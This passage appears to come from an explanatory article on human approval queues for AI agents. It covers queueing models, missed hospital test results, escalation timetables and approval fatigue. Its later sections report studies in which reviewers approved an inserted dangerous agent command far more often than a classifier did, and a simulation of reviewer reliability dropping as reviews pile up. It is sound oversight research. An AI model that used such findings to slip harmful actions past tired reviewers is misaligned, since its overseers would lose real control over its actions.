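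Barabási derives a power law for waiting times from this spread of priorities. The probability of waiting τ steps is proportional to 1/τ, so a wait twice as long is half as likely. Under an exponential distribution, by contrast, very long waits practically never happen.

*Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, 2006) gives an exact formula for waiting times on the two-task list. With p at 0.99, the person does 97% of tasks in the first step, but about one in 350 waits more than 100 steps. The average wait is two steps, so a dashboard that showed only the average would hide the long waits.

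The list can also vary in length, as an operator queue does. If requests arrive faster than the person can handle them, a share of 1 − 1/ρ is never answered, where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the handling rate. With eight requests an hour and an operator who can handle six, that share is 25%. The top three-quarters by priority fill the operator's time, so the lowest quarter is never reached. In first-come order, every request would eventually be answered, but the waits would keep getting longer.

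In later models, the pattern also appears without strict ranking. *A generalization of Barabási priority model of human dynamics* (2012) reports similar bursts when a person's chance of choosing a task is proportional to its priority. A few extremely long jobs also produce long waits under any ordering rule, according to *Heavy-tailed Distributions In Stochastic Dynamical Models* (2011).

### The letters, the e-mails and the dispute

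Oliveira and Barabási (2005), in *Human Dynamics*, tested the idea on the letters of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Darwin answered 32% of the letters he received and Einstein 24%. Most replies took less than ten days (63% of Darwin's, 53% of Einstein's), but a few took years. In October 1921, Einstein answered a letter from September 1920, explaining that he was "eating myself through a mountain of correspondence". The delays fit a power law with exponent 3/2, which the model predicts when the length of the list can vary.

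The data are rough because Oliveira and Barabási counted the next letter to the same person as the reply. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that many of the longest apparent delays were gaps before old acquaintances resumed contact.

*On The Waiting Time for A M/M/1 Queue with Impatience* (Wang and Wu, 2017) casts doubt on the explanation. In its model, the writer discards any letter older than a fixed age and answers the newest remaining letter first. Wang and Wu prove that the waits then follow a power law only if letters arrive exactly as fast as the writer answers them. Darwin and Einstein received far more letters than they answered. Wang and Wu suggest that the two men ignored just enough letters from strangers that the rest arrived as fast as they answered them. The model's ordering rule differs from Barabási's, so the proof doesn't refute his model.

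Barabási used e-mail records from a university server and found that reply times followed a power law with an exponent of about 1. Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005), in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, reanalysed the reply times of 760 users. They found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fitted far better, even though they had started by giving the power law a 90% chance of being right. They also objected that when Barabási's model best matches the data, the person does 99.9% of tasks immediately.

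In their *Reply to Comment*, Barabási, Goh and Vázquez conceded that a log-normal distribution might fit some users just as well. They defended the mechanism with a new measurement that timed each reply from the first message the user sent after the e-mail arrived. By this measure, people answered a large share of their mail at the first opportunity. The three also complained that the critics had no mechanism of their own.

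The critics, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, later offered their own explanation in *On universality in human correspondence activity* (2009). They attribute the timing of letters to people's changing needs over a lifetime and their habit of writing several letters in one sitting. Their model passed a statistical test for all 16 correspondents they studied, including Darwin and Einstein. But the test covers the gaps between letters sent, not the delay between a request and its answer, which a queue's owner needs to know.

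For an operator queue, the cause of the delays matters more than which distribution fits them. Both distributions have many quick answers and a few very late ones, and differ mainly in how common the most extreme delays are. If operators neglect requests because they rank them low, the remedy is a different order, but if they do so because they clear the queue only occasionally, clearing it regularly would help more.

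Some tasks also seem never to get done. Maillart, Sornette and colleagues (2010), in *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics*, used Google's logs to see how quickly people replaced 44 outdated browser versions after a prompt to update. Nearly all users of some versions updated fairly soon, but use of others, such as Safari 2, fell very slowly and seemed to level off above zero. Updating a browser is much less work than reviewing a deployment, though ignoring the prompt also has milder consequences for the user.

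### Getting old requests answered or refused

The software can raise a request's priority as it waits. One simple rule multiplies the minutes waited by a weight, say 4 for urgent requests and 1 for routine ones. A routine request that has waited two hours then outranks an urgent one that has waited less than 30 minutes. *Time Dependent Priority Queues* describes a family of such rules that ranges from Cobham's fixed classes to first-come order.

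Urgent requests wait longer under this version. In the example with accurate labels, the standard formula for it gives an urgent wait of 39 minutes instead of 13.5, while the routine wait falls only from 135 minutes to 120. The oldest routine requests benefit most, because newer requests can no longer overtake them indefinitely. A larger weight would shorten urgent waits and lengthen routine ones.

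A team can instead reserve a share of its time for old requests, for example by having operators take the oldest one every tenth time. Occasional random choices have a similar effect in Barabási's model. If the person picks at random one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, fewer than one task in 10,000 waits more than 100 steps, but the share done in the first step falls from 97% to 84%. If each request takes ten minutes, an urgent request that arrives just as a reserved turn starts will wait about ten minutes longer. A reserved share doesn't add capacity, so in an overloaded queue other requests will go unanswered instead.

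Neither measure helps if most labels are wrong. The queue's owners should therefore set the priority and have agents supply facts such as the deadline, what is blocked and what happens if nobody answers. Software can check some of these facts against other records. The deployment request has a deadline of 15:00, but missing it only means paying for two databases for another day. A rule based on the cost of delay would class the request as routine, however urgently the agent described it.

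Somebody has to write such rules and keep them up to date, and the rules will give the wrong priority to emergencies that nobody foresaw. Agents could be allowed to contest the priority a request is given, with a daily limit on how many urgent requests each team's agents may file. Each urgent request would then use up part of the team's allowance, but the limit will be too low on a day when many things really go wrong.

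If the queue is overloaded, some requests won't get done whatever the order, and the owners should refuse them openly. AWS warns in its guidance on human oversight against approval workflows with no time limit or fallback. Refusing early is better than relying on either one, because the agent can change its plan without waiting for the deadline.

The team has to refuse more requests than the excess over capacity. If eight requests arrive an hour and the operator can answer six, refusing two leaves the operator no spare time. Refusing 2.6 an hour brings the mean wait down to 90 minutes, and refusing 3.2 brings it down to 40. So the team turns away 40% of requests, some of them worthwhile, to answer the rest within a reasonable time. If a refused request was for a compulsory approval, the agent has to leave that step undone.

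Refusals should follow a rule that software can apply, because having a person read each request before refusing it takes much of the time the refusal was meant to save. Each refusal needs a recorded reason and, if there is one, the date after which the agent may ask again.

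## Getting a person to take a request and finish it

Even a request at the top of the list isn't finished until someone notices it, accepts it as theirs, does the work and reports the result. The queue may store the DNS request correctly while every engineer on the team believes a colleague is handling it. Researchers have measured the same problem with abnormal test results in hospitals.

### How often hospitals miss a result

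When a laboratory or radiologist reports an abnormal test result, the report waits in a clinician's list until somebody acts on it. Casalino and colleagues (2009) examined the records of 5,434 patients at 23 US primary care practices to see whether patients had heard about such results. Kram (2009), in *Some Patients Are Not Notified of Abnormal Test Results*, reports 135 apparent failures to tell the patient or to record having done so among 1,889 abnormal results, a rate of 7.1%. Clinics may have told some of those patients by phone without recording the call.

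Medical practices failed to tell patients about clinically significant outpatient test results at rates from 0% to 26%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Frequency of failure to inform patients of clinically significant outpatient test results* (2009), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. Practices that mixed paper and electronic records did worse than those with full electronic records or no electronic records. *Patients don't hear of abnormal results 7% of time* (O'Reilly, 2009) reported that few practices had rules for handling results and that practices often left the process to each doctor.

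*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked electronic alerts at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its clinics. Of 123,638 scans and X-rays, 1,196 showed something serious enough for the radiologist to send an alert. After two weeks, clinicians hadn't opened 18.1% of the alerts. After four weeks, 92 patients (7.7%) had received no follow-up, such as another test. Most of those 92 results raised suspicion of a new cancer, and 11 patients turned out to have one.

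Newer figures are no better. Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024), in *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, used an algorithm to search records at US veterans' hospitals between 2020 and 2022. It flagged as potentially missed 25% of abnormal results that could indicate bowel cancer and 33% of those that could indicate lung cancer. Nobody checked the flagged records by hand, and the tests and time limits differed from those in Houston, so these figures don't show that hospitals have got worse. Rates also depend heavily on the definitions used. *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’*, a study of British primary care, cites a review of US research in which the share of laboratory tests without follow-up ranged from 6.8% to 62%.

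### Alerts lost among other alerts

The simplest reason people miss a notification is that they receive too many. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, an analysis of veterans' hospitals' own investigations of delays, describes a clinician who received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. Another clinician processed several results at once, overlooked a positive stool test and never ordered the colonoscopy.

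Sometimes operators get no message that a request is waiting. HiveMQ's *Respond to a Feedback Request* documents a platform whose agents can ask permission to stop a production line. Requests appear on the agent's own page rather than in a separate inbox, and a counter elsewhere shows how many agents are waiting. The platform sends email notifications only if someone has switched them on for the agent's network. Otherwise, a request may time out before an operator opens the page.

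The DNS request should therefore arrive in a channel that carries only requests for action, not messages such as "deployment succeeded". Singh and colleagues also suggest retracting alerts that are no longer needed, for instance when the radiologist has already phoned. Agents can also withdraw requests they no longer need, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate decision. The queue then has to remove the notification as well as the request.

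A phone call is harder to miss than an alert. In Houston, 1.5% of patients lacked follow-up when the radiologist had also spoken to a clinician, compared with 11.3% of patients who weren't admitted to hospital and had only an alert sent about them. But the hospital required calls only for emergencies, which would have received faster attention anyway. Calls interrupt the operator's other work, so they are best kept for requests that haven't progressed after messages.

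### One owner, with a deputy

When a trainee or specialist at a Houston hospital ordered a scan, the software alerted both that person and, as a safeguard, the patient's regular doctor. Clinicians left 24% of these double alerts unopened, compared with 12% of single ones. They missed follow-up on 8.7% of double alerts and 6.6% of single ones, a smaller gap that became statistically significant only after adjustment for other differences. After that adjustment, double alerts had about twice the odds of missed follow-up. Singh and colleagues suspect that each recipient relied on the other. Seven of the clinicians they phoned about missing follow-up volunteered that following up was somebody else's job.

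A team channel has the same weakness. If six engineers see the DNS request, each can reasonably assume that another will take it. Mumega promises "No stuck tasks", but its guide describes no reminder or time limit for unclaimed tasks, so they can still get stuck in the human queue.

Under the no-loss rule, each request already has an owner when it arrives, and the queue should notify only that person. The queue should also name a deputy, but notify the deputy only when the request passes to them. If Maria owns the DNS request and Tom is her deputy, Tom replaces her as the owner when he is notified.

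A single owner may be away. In one of the veterans' hospital cases, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave and nobody else received them. In another, a clinician covering for a colleague got more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. The queue should therefore take the names of the owner and the deputy from the current rota, and the deputy needs enough free time to do the extra work. tianpan.co's *When No One Answers the Escalation*, a blog post without measurements, argues that only people on the rota count as capacity, whatever the organisation chart looks like.

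### Opening a request doesn't mean doing it

Many systems count a message as handled once somebody has opened it. At a hospital in Houston, whether an alert had been opened was a poor guide to whether the patient got follow-up. Patients did not get it after 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 92 missed results, 71 had an alert that someone had opened.

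The software may have contributed, because an alert disappeared from the clinician's screen as soon as they clicked on it. A doctor who opened an alert between two patients, meaning to order a scan later, no longer had it on the list as a reminder. Clinicians still followed up most of the alerts they hadn't opened, after seeing the report some other way.

An operator queue needs to record viewing, claiming and finishing as separate events. Viewing a request should change nothing. A claim should pause the reminders until its lease ends, and only a recorded outcome should take the request off the list. Singh and colleagues recommend much the same for hospitals, where unopened alerts would stay on the screen, perhaps indefinitely, until a clinician signed a statement of what they had done.

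### The Newcastle letters

In September 2023, the hospital trust in Newcastle upon Tyne said it was reviewing 24,000 documents, including discharge summaries and clinic letters, that might never have reached patients' family doctors (GPs) (HTN, *Newcastle Hospitals “identifies documents which may not have been sent to GPs”*, 2023).

The cause was an approval step that required a second clinician to sign off a letter drafted by one member of staff before it could go out. Without a correct sign-off, the letter stayed in a consultant's document folder, according to The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters*. About 6,000 of the letters came from the previous year. UKAuthority's *Five years of missed EHR issue at Newcastle Hospital* cites a BBC claim that few staff knew the folder existed. Staff raised the problem around the time of a routine inspection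 in summer 2023, and a review then found that most consultants had unsent letters.

Some of the 24,000 letters may be duplicates or have been created by mistake, so fewer patients may have been affected. Even so, this was in effect a queue of approval requests in which thousands were lost, though none were deleted. Each letter sat in the folder of a consultant who could have approved it but got no reminder, and its author had little reason to think it hadn't been sent. A weekly count of unsigned letters, sent to a manager outside the clinics, would probably have exposed the problem within a month.

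The GPs could have noticed the gap only if they knew that a letter was due. Smith and Evans (2024), in *Clinical correspondence failures between point of care*, a presentation to the region's NHS board, observe that recipients often aren't expecting a document by a particular date, so its absence doesn't alert them. They estimate that 0.1% of the documents and results sent to the region's GPs each year, or about 15,000, fail to arrive, though they extrapolated this from a single surgery. They recommend proof of delivery, which the sender would be responsible for checking. Some GPs may have noticed the missing letters, since a reader commenting in Pulse (2023), a magazine for GPs, asked whether nobody at the trust had wondered about all the calls chasing old discharge summaries.

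### Handing over half-finished work

Suppose Maria has claimed the DNS request and typed the new address into the provider's form, but hasn't published it because she is waiting for a colleague to confirm that the data has finished copying. Her shift ends at 14:00. If she goes home without handing the request over, her lease lapses and the request returns to the list looking untouched, even though her unpublished change is still in the DNS account. The next engineer might publish it too early, along with some other edit.

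A written note attached to the request prevents this:

> The new address was saved as a draft at 13:40 but has not been published, so the live record still has the old value. The remaining steps are to publish the draft and check the record once Ana in the database team confirms that copying has finished. Tom accepted this task at 13:55.

The last line matters because Maria should remain the owner until Tom accepts. Otherwise she will think she has handed the work over before he has seen it. The note also has to make sense to someone who doesn't know the task. *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, a survey of primary care clinicians at US veterans' hospitals, found that almost half often didn't know the clinical significance of the results when they had to look up tests a specialist had ordered for a patient.

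The person who did the work should confirm that it is finished, because a colleague who closes the request for them is guessing. A plain "Done" button is too easy to press without doing the work. In one of the veterans' hospital cases, a note asked a clinician to correct an order, and the clinician signed off the note without correcting the order. The DNS request could require Maria or Tom to enter the value now in the live record, which software can compare with its own lookup.

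The team also has to decide what counts as finished. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* found that one in seven actions recommended by radiologists at a US institution never took place. It counted a referral as complete once the patient had kept the appointment, whether or not anyone then reached a diagnosis. Likewise, the engineer can finish her part and correctly report that the record has changed, but the migration isn't complete while some servers are still using the old address.

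### A timetable for the DNS request

Suppose version 4.12 has been running since the day before, and the agent files the DNS request at 09:00 with a deadline of 17:00. The timetable below applies as long as nobody has claimed the request. The last column shows how many requests would still be waiting at each time in the earlier example of one operator at 90% utilisation, even if the operator worked steadily and forgot nothing.

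| Time | What the queue does | Still waiting from ordinary load |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Makes Maria the owner and Tom the deputy, and notifies Maria | 90% |
| 11:00 | Sends Maria one reminder | 27% |
| 13:00 | Moves the request to Tom and tells them both | 8% |
| 14:30 | Phones the team lead, who must take it, assign it to someone by name or refuse it | 3% |
| 16:00 | Warns the lead that this is the last safe time to start, since the job takes about 42 minutes | 1% |
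| 17:00 | Records the request as expired and tells the agent | Under 1% |

The later times come from working backwards from the deadline, so that each new person still has time to do the job. The timing of the first reminder depends on the normal wait. If the queue sent it after 30 minutes, two-thirds of all requests would trigger one, and Maria would soon learn to ignore them. A reminder after two hours means the wait is slightly unusual.

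The timetable pauses when someone claims the request. If the lease lapses, the timetable should resume at the current time of day, because restarting from the first reminder would use up the hours left for Tom and the lead. Requests filed at night need a separate rule. The queue can hold the DNS request until morning, but if the deadline falls before then, the queue should call someone at once or tell the agent that nobody is on duty.

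Deadlines can also vary with the consequences of delay. US veterans' hospitals must tell patients about an abnormal test result within seven days if it requires treatment and within 14 if it doesn't, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Adherence to national guidelines for timeliness of test results communication to patients* (2022). If an outage is stopping customers from ordering, all the steps above might have to happen within 20 minutes.

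Some trial evidence supports escalating a request in steps. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which researchers searched records for delayed follow-up, then emailed the clinicians, telephoned them, and finally informed the clinical directors. Patients got follow-up and a diagnosis sooner. Some clinicians still didn't respond, which limited the benefit. The review concludes that such schemes need a backup.

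### Why reminders add to the load

Reading reminders takes time, and a busy operator has little to spare. At 90% utilisation, one operator has about eight requests waiting and six free minutes in each hour. If the queue sends a reminder for each waiting request every half-hour, the operator gets 16 reminders an hour. At 30 seconds each, reading them takes eight minutes, which is more than the operator has free. The operator falls behind, more requests wait, and the queue sends more reminders.

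Combining them helps less than one might expect. An operator who got a single list of waiting requests every half-hour and spent a minute on it would use two minutes an hour, raising utilisation from 90% to about 93% and the mean wait from 90 minutes to about 140. This estimate excludes the time people need to resume work after an interruption.

A reminder helps when someone has forgotten a request, but not when everyone is busy. A week after the Houston researchers phoned clinicians about 92 missed cases, the clinicians had taken the right action in half of them, which suggests how common forgetting can be. So the queue should send reminders mainly for requests that have waited unusually long, have a lapsed claim or are close to their deadline. If most requests reach that point, the team is short of people, and more reminders will make things worse.

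The 2024 trial that produced the newer hospital figures shows how hard the problem is to fix. Zubkoff and colleagues coached teams at 11 veterans' hospitals, and each hospital chose its own remedies from a list. Ten gave patients better access to their results, six cut unnecessary notifications, and five monitored for breakdowns. None gave clinicians more time to review results and act on them, though that was also on the list. The follow-up rate for possible bowel cancer was 76.0% before the programme and 75.4% during it, and the rate for lung cancer didn't change detectably either. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and its results are not evidence that extra time would have worked. The worst-performing hospital doubled its follow-up rate on one measure, from 27.8% to 55.6%, but an unusually bad figure often improves without any intervention.

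Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues found that reorganising staff at veterans' hospitals into care teams was associated with fewer missed follow-ups for most cancer-related tests, but only for a short time (*Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, 2024).

### How far the comparison holds

Test results and agents' requests both reach a busy person through software, from a sender who isn't in the room, and nothing alerts anyone if that person does nothing. The failures described above come from those shared conditions, so anyone running an operator queue should expect all of them: crowded alerts, unclear ownership, an absent owner, and a click mistaken for an action.

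The rates don't transfer to operator queues. A clinician usually knows the patient or ordered the test, while an operator may never have heard of the agent's task, which could make neglect more likely. The Houston alerts were also rare, at about one scan in a hundred, whereas agents can file requests far more freely. Hospitals also measure lateness in weeks, so under Houston's four-week limit, the DNS request could be handled long after the migration had failed and still count as on time.

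In other ways, operator queues have the easier problem. Software can look up the DNS record to see whether anyone has changed it, while a hospital often has to search a patient's notes or phone the doctor. The Hospitalist's *Outpatients Often Are Not Notified of Clinically Significant Test Results* lists good practices from Casalino's study, including telling patients about normal results too and asking them to call if they have heard nothing by a certain time. An agent that sends a request can store a similar deadline and check every time, whereas patients may forget to call.

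### Unanswered requests from AI agents

No published study appears to measure how often operators leave agents' requests unanswered. The closest evidence concerns pull requests, which are code changes proposed for a project's maintainers to accept or reject. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agents' pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's.

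Maintainers can accept a change without commenting, so that figure isn't a rate of neglect. In the same study, projects merged an average of 34.5% of agents' pull requests with no human review, and 30.5% of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found some review activity on 71% of agents' pull requests, but on most of those, only other AI agents had reviewed the code. Its figures imply that about 30% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person. Maintainers may have read others without leaving a record.

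Some pull requests go unanswered. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejected pull requests from agents by cause and reports that a "substantial fraction" closed without meaningful human involvement, often after a long silence or through an automatic clean-up. This also happens to human contributors. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) cites earlier research in which changes stayed unresolved because maintainers didn't follow up, or because contributors didn't respond to comments and mostly left without explaining why.

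A well-staffed company queue ought to leave fewer requests unanswered than a public project does, because its operators are paid to answer and a project's maintainers don't owe strangers a reply. A team can calculate its own rate of unanswered requests if it records whether each one expired or was refused, and whether anyone had claimed it.

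## Whether the person approving is really checking

A queue records who answered a request and when, but not whether that person read it. An operator who studies the deployment request for ten minutes and one who clicks "Approve" without reading it leave the same entry, and the agent deploys either way. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests, is therefore hard to see in the queue's records. The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know which requests should be refused.

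### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for.

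Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the classifier disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. If people had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they would have caught six. If they could have overruled its blocks, and had chosen as these testers did, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would have gone ahead. Real users would probably take more care over a command that software had just blocked, especially if the screen told them it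 had been blocked.

The exact figures are uncertain. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, and a developer with customers' data at stake would presumably look harder. On the other hand, the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have helped them catch it. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands they refused, so nobody can tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Correcting for these problems could change the 13.6% a good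 deal, but it probably wouldn't close the gap to 89%.

Records of real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

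The testers did poorly as reviewers, but they were answering a stream of routine prompts in the middle of other work. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally still makes sense if the reviews are rare enough, and the requests complete enough, that the person stops to think.

### Why people push back on plans

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans presented for approval. A plan is in ordinary language, comes up far less often than a command, and concerns something the user already has an opinion about. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for stepping in also concerned how the agent was handling the work: it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked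 for (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users read them more carefully, because most commands are harmless and a user may send back a safe plan because they want something different. Still, it suggests that a person's judgement is most useful for reviewing plans. An operator can judge whether the company should move its database this afternoon, and in what order, much more reliably than whether the fortieth shell command of the day is safe.

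Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these seven. Excluding the most harmless one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, they let through 32%.

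Several things made the task easier. The session was short, each prompt described the action in plain language, and participants were supposed to refuse more than a third of the actions. They had also answered questions beforehand about what they would want an assistant to do, which must have got them thinking about the subject.

Yan's other two groups had fewer prompts but weren't more careful. In one, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent only the other ten to participants, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions. In the other, participants first wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they saw. Perhaps writing a rule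 made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

That last comparison is weak, because people saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them, and Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment. But it counts against the idea that reducing the number of prompts is enough to make people read the rest.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for fatigue over months instead of minutes. It covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public software projects in 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (Most of the rest were comments, so this isn't the share of changes that were merged.) The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%,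 from 1.01 in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last.

The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes waiting time, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers spent longer reading. Yu and colleagues think reviews were probably backing up.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, been overloaded and settled for approval, or got used to approving. Yu and colleagues favour habit, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most were also the ones whose comments fell most. They argue that if those reviewers had simply come to trust the agents, they would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

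This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers usually comment when they find a problem. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they acknowledge is a crucial gap, and the makers of all four agents they analysed separately updated them during the year. They did rule out some simpler explanations, since the pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell while approval of agents' rose. So the change is specific to agents, but either better code or growing carelessness about agents would produce it.

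Developers' own accounts suggest that at least some of the change is carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The last figure is probably too high, since people tend to overstate their own diligence. One practitioner said approving everything was the only way to keep the benefit of the agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

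In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% did so. The share was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

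These findings are self-reported, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. The one encouraging result is that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands and changes to production settings without careful checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that agents show a similar preview of what an action will change.

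### Justified trust can still miss the bad request

Reviewers may come to approve more requests out of habit or out of well-founded trust. The difference matters for judging the reviewer, but less for safety. Anthropic's testers had seen dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one, so they reasonably expected another harmless one. Nearly all of those who had seen 50 or more approved the dangerous command.

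A run of good requests is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 6% of an agent's requests were harmful, an operator would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 50. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand is harmful, the operator would need to see about 3,000 requests in a row turn out well. These figures assume that harmful requests arrive at random and that somebody checks how every request turned out, rather than counting it as good because an operator approved it.

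Past requests may also differ from the next one. Forty successful deployments of small changes are some evidence that the forty-first will succeed, but very little evidence that deleting the old database is safe. How carefully an operator checks a request should therefore depend on the action, however good the agent's record is. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

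### What an approval rate can't show

Managers who worry about careless approval often look first at the approval rate. The table compares five invented reviewers on 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.90% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses ten harmless requests by mistake | 0 | 10 | 99.90% |
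| Catches 13.6% of harmful requests, like Anthropic's testers | 1 or 2 | 0 | 99.98% or 99.99% |
| Refuses 3% over matters of style and never notices harm | 0 | 300 | 97.00% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who gets every difficult decision wrong both approve 99.9% of requests. The reviewer with the lowest approval rate looks the strictest but stops none of the requests that should be stopped. So the 97% approval rate in Claude Code isn't evidence of carelessness on its own. The experiment with the dangerous command is much better evidence, because Anthropic knew the right answer to that prompt. To learn how well its own operators check, a company has to track what happened after each approval or include some requests whose right answer it already knows.

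Rarity also makes harmful requests harder to notice. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for targets in pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport screeners had the same problem. Real targets can be even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that about three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer have it.

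Psychologists mostly explain this as a shift in how much evidence people require. People who rarely find anything answer "nothing there" sooner and notice only the most obvious and typical targets, according to *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*. Such an operator would stop a command to delete the production database but approve a deployment with one wrong setting.

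Part of the shift is rational. Suppose wrongly approving a deployment costs 300 minutes of staff time and wrongly refusing it costs 10. Let L be how many times more likely the evidence in front of the operator is if the request is harmful than if it is harmless. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

L × (odds that a request is harmful) × 300 > 10

If half of all requests are harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 1, and the operator should refuse unless the evidence favours a harmless request by more than 30 to 1. If ten in 10,000 are harmful, the odds are 1 to 999, and the operator should refuse only if the evidence favours a harmful request by more than 33 to 1. When harmful requests are this rare, a faint suspicion is nearly always wrong, so even an attentive operator will let some of them through. The remedy is to include better evidence in the request, such as test results the operator can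 check, because more effort on the same thin description won't help much.

Forcing people to slow down doesn't seem to help either, at least with pictures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also caused more false alarms. Reading a command isn't the same as searching a picture, so operators may respond differently. But their queue shares the two conditions that matter here: harmful requests are rare, and nobody tells operators about the ones they missed.

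### A simulation in which asking more is less safe

If attention runs out, sending people more requests might let more harm through. Turan simulated this with the 125 coding-agent actions and the automated guard from the study of disagreement about risk. The guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number ℓ of reviews so far:

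r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. If the guard sends all 125 actions, the reviewer checks nearly half of them at 20% reliability.

A dangerous action goes ahead if the guard doesn't ask about it or if the reviewer misses it. As the guard asks about more actions, it lets fewer through itself and the reviewer misses more. Turan looked for the share of actions that gave the lowest total:

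| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
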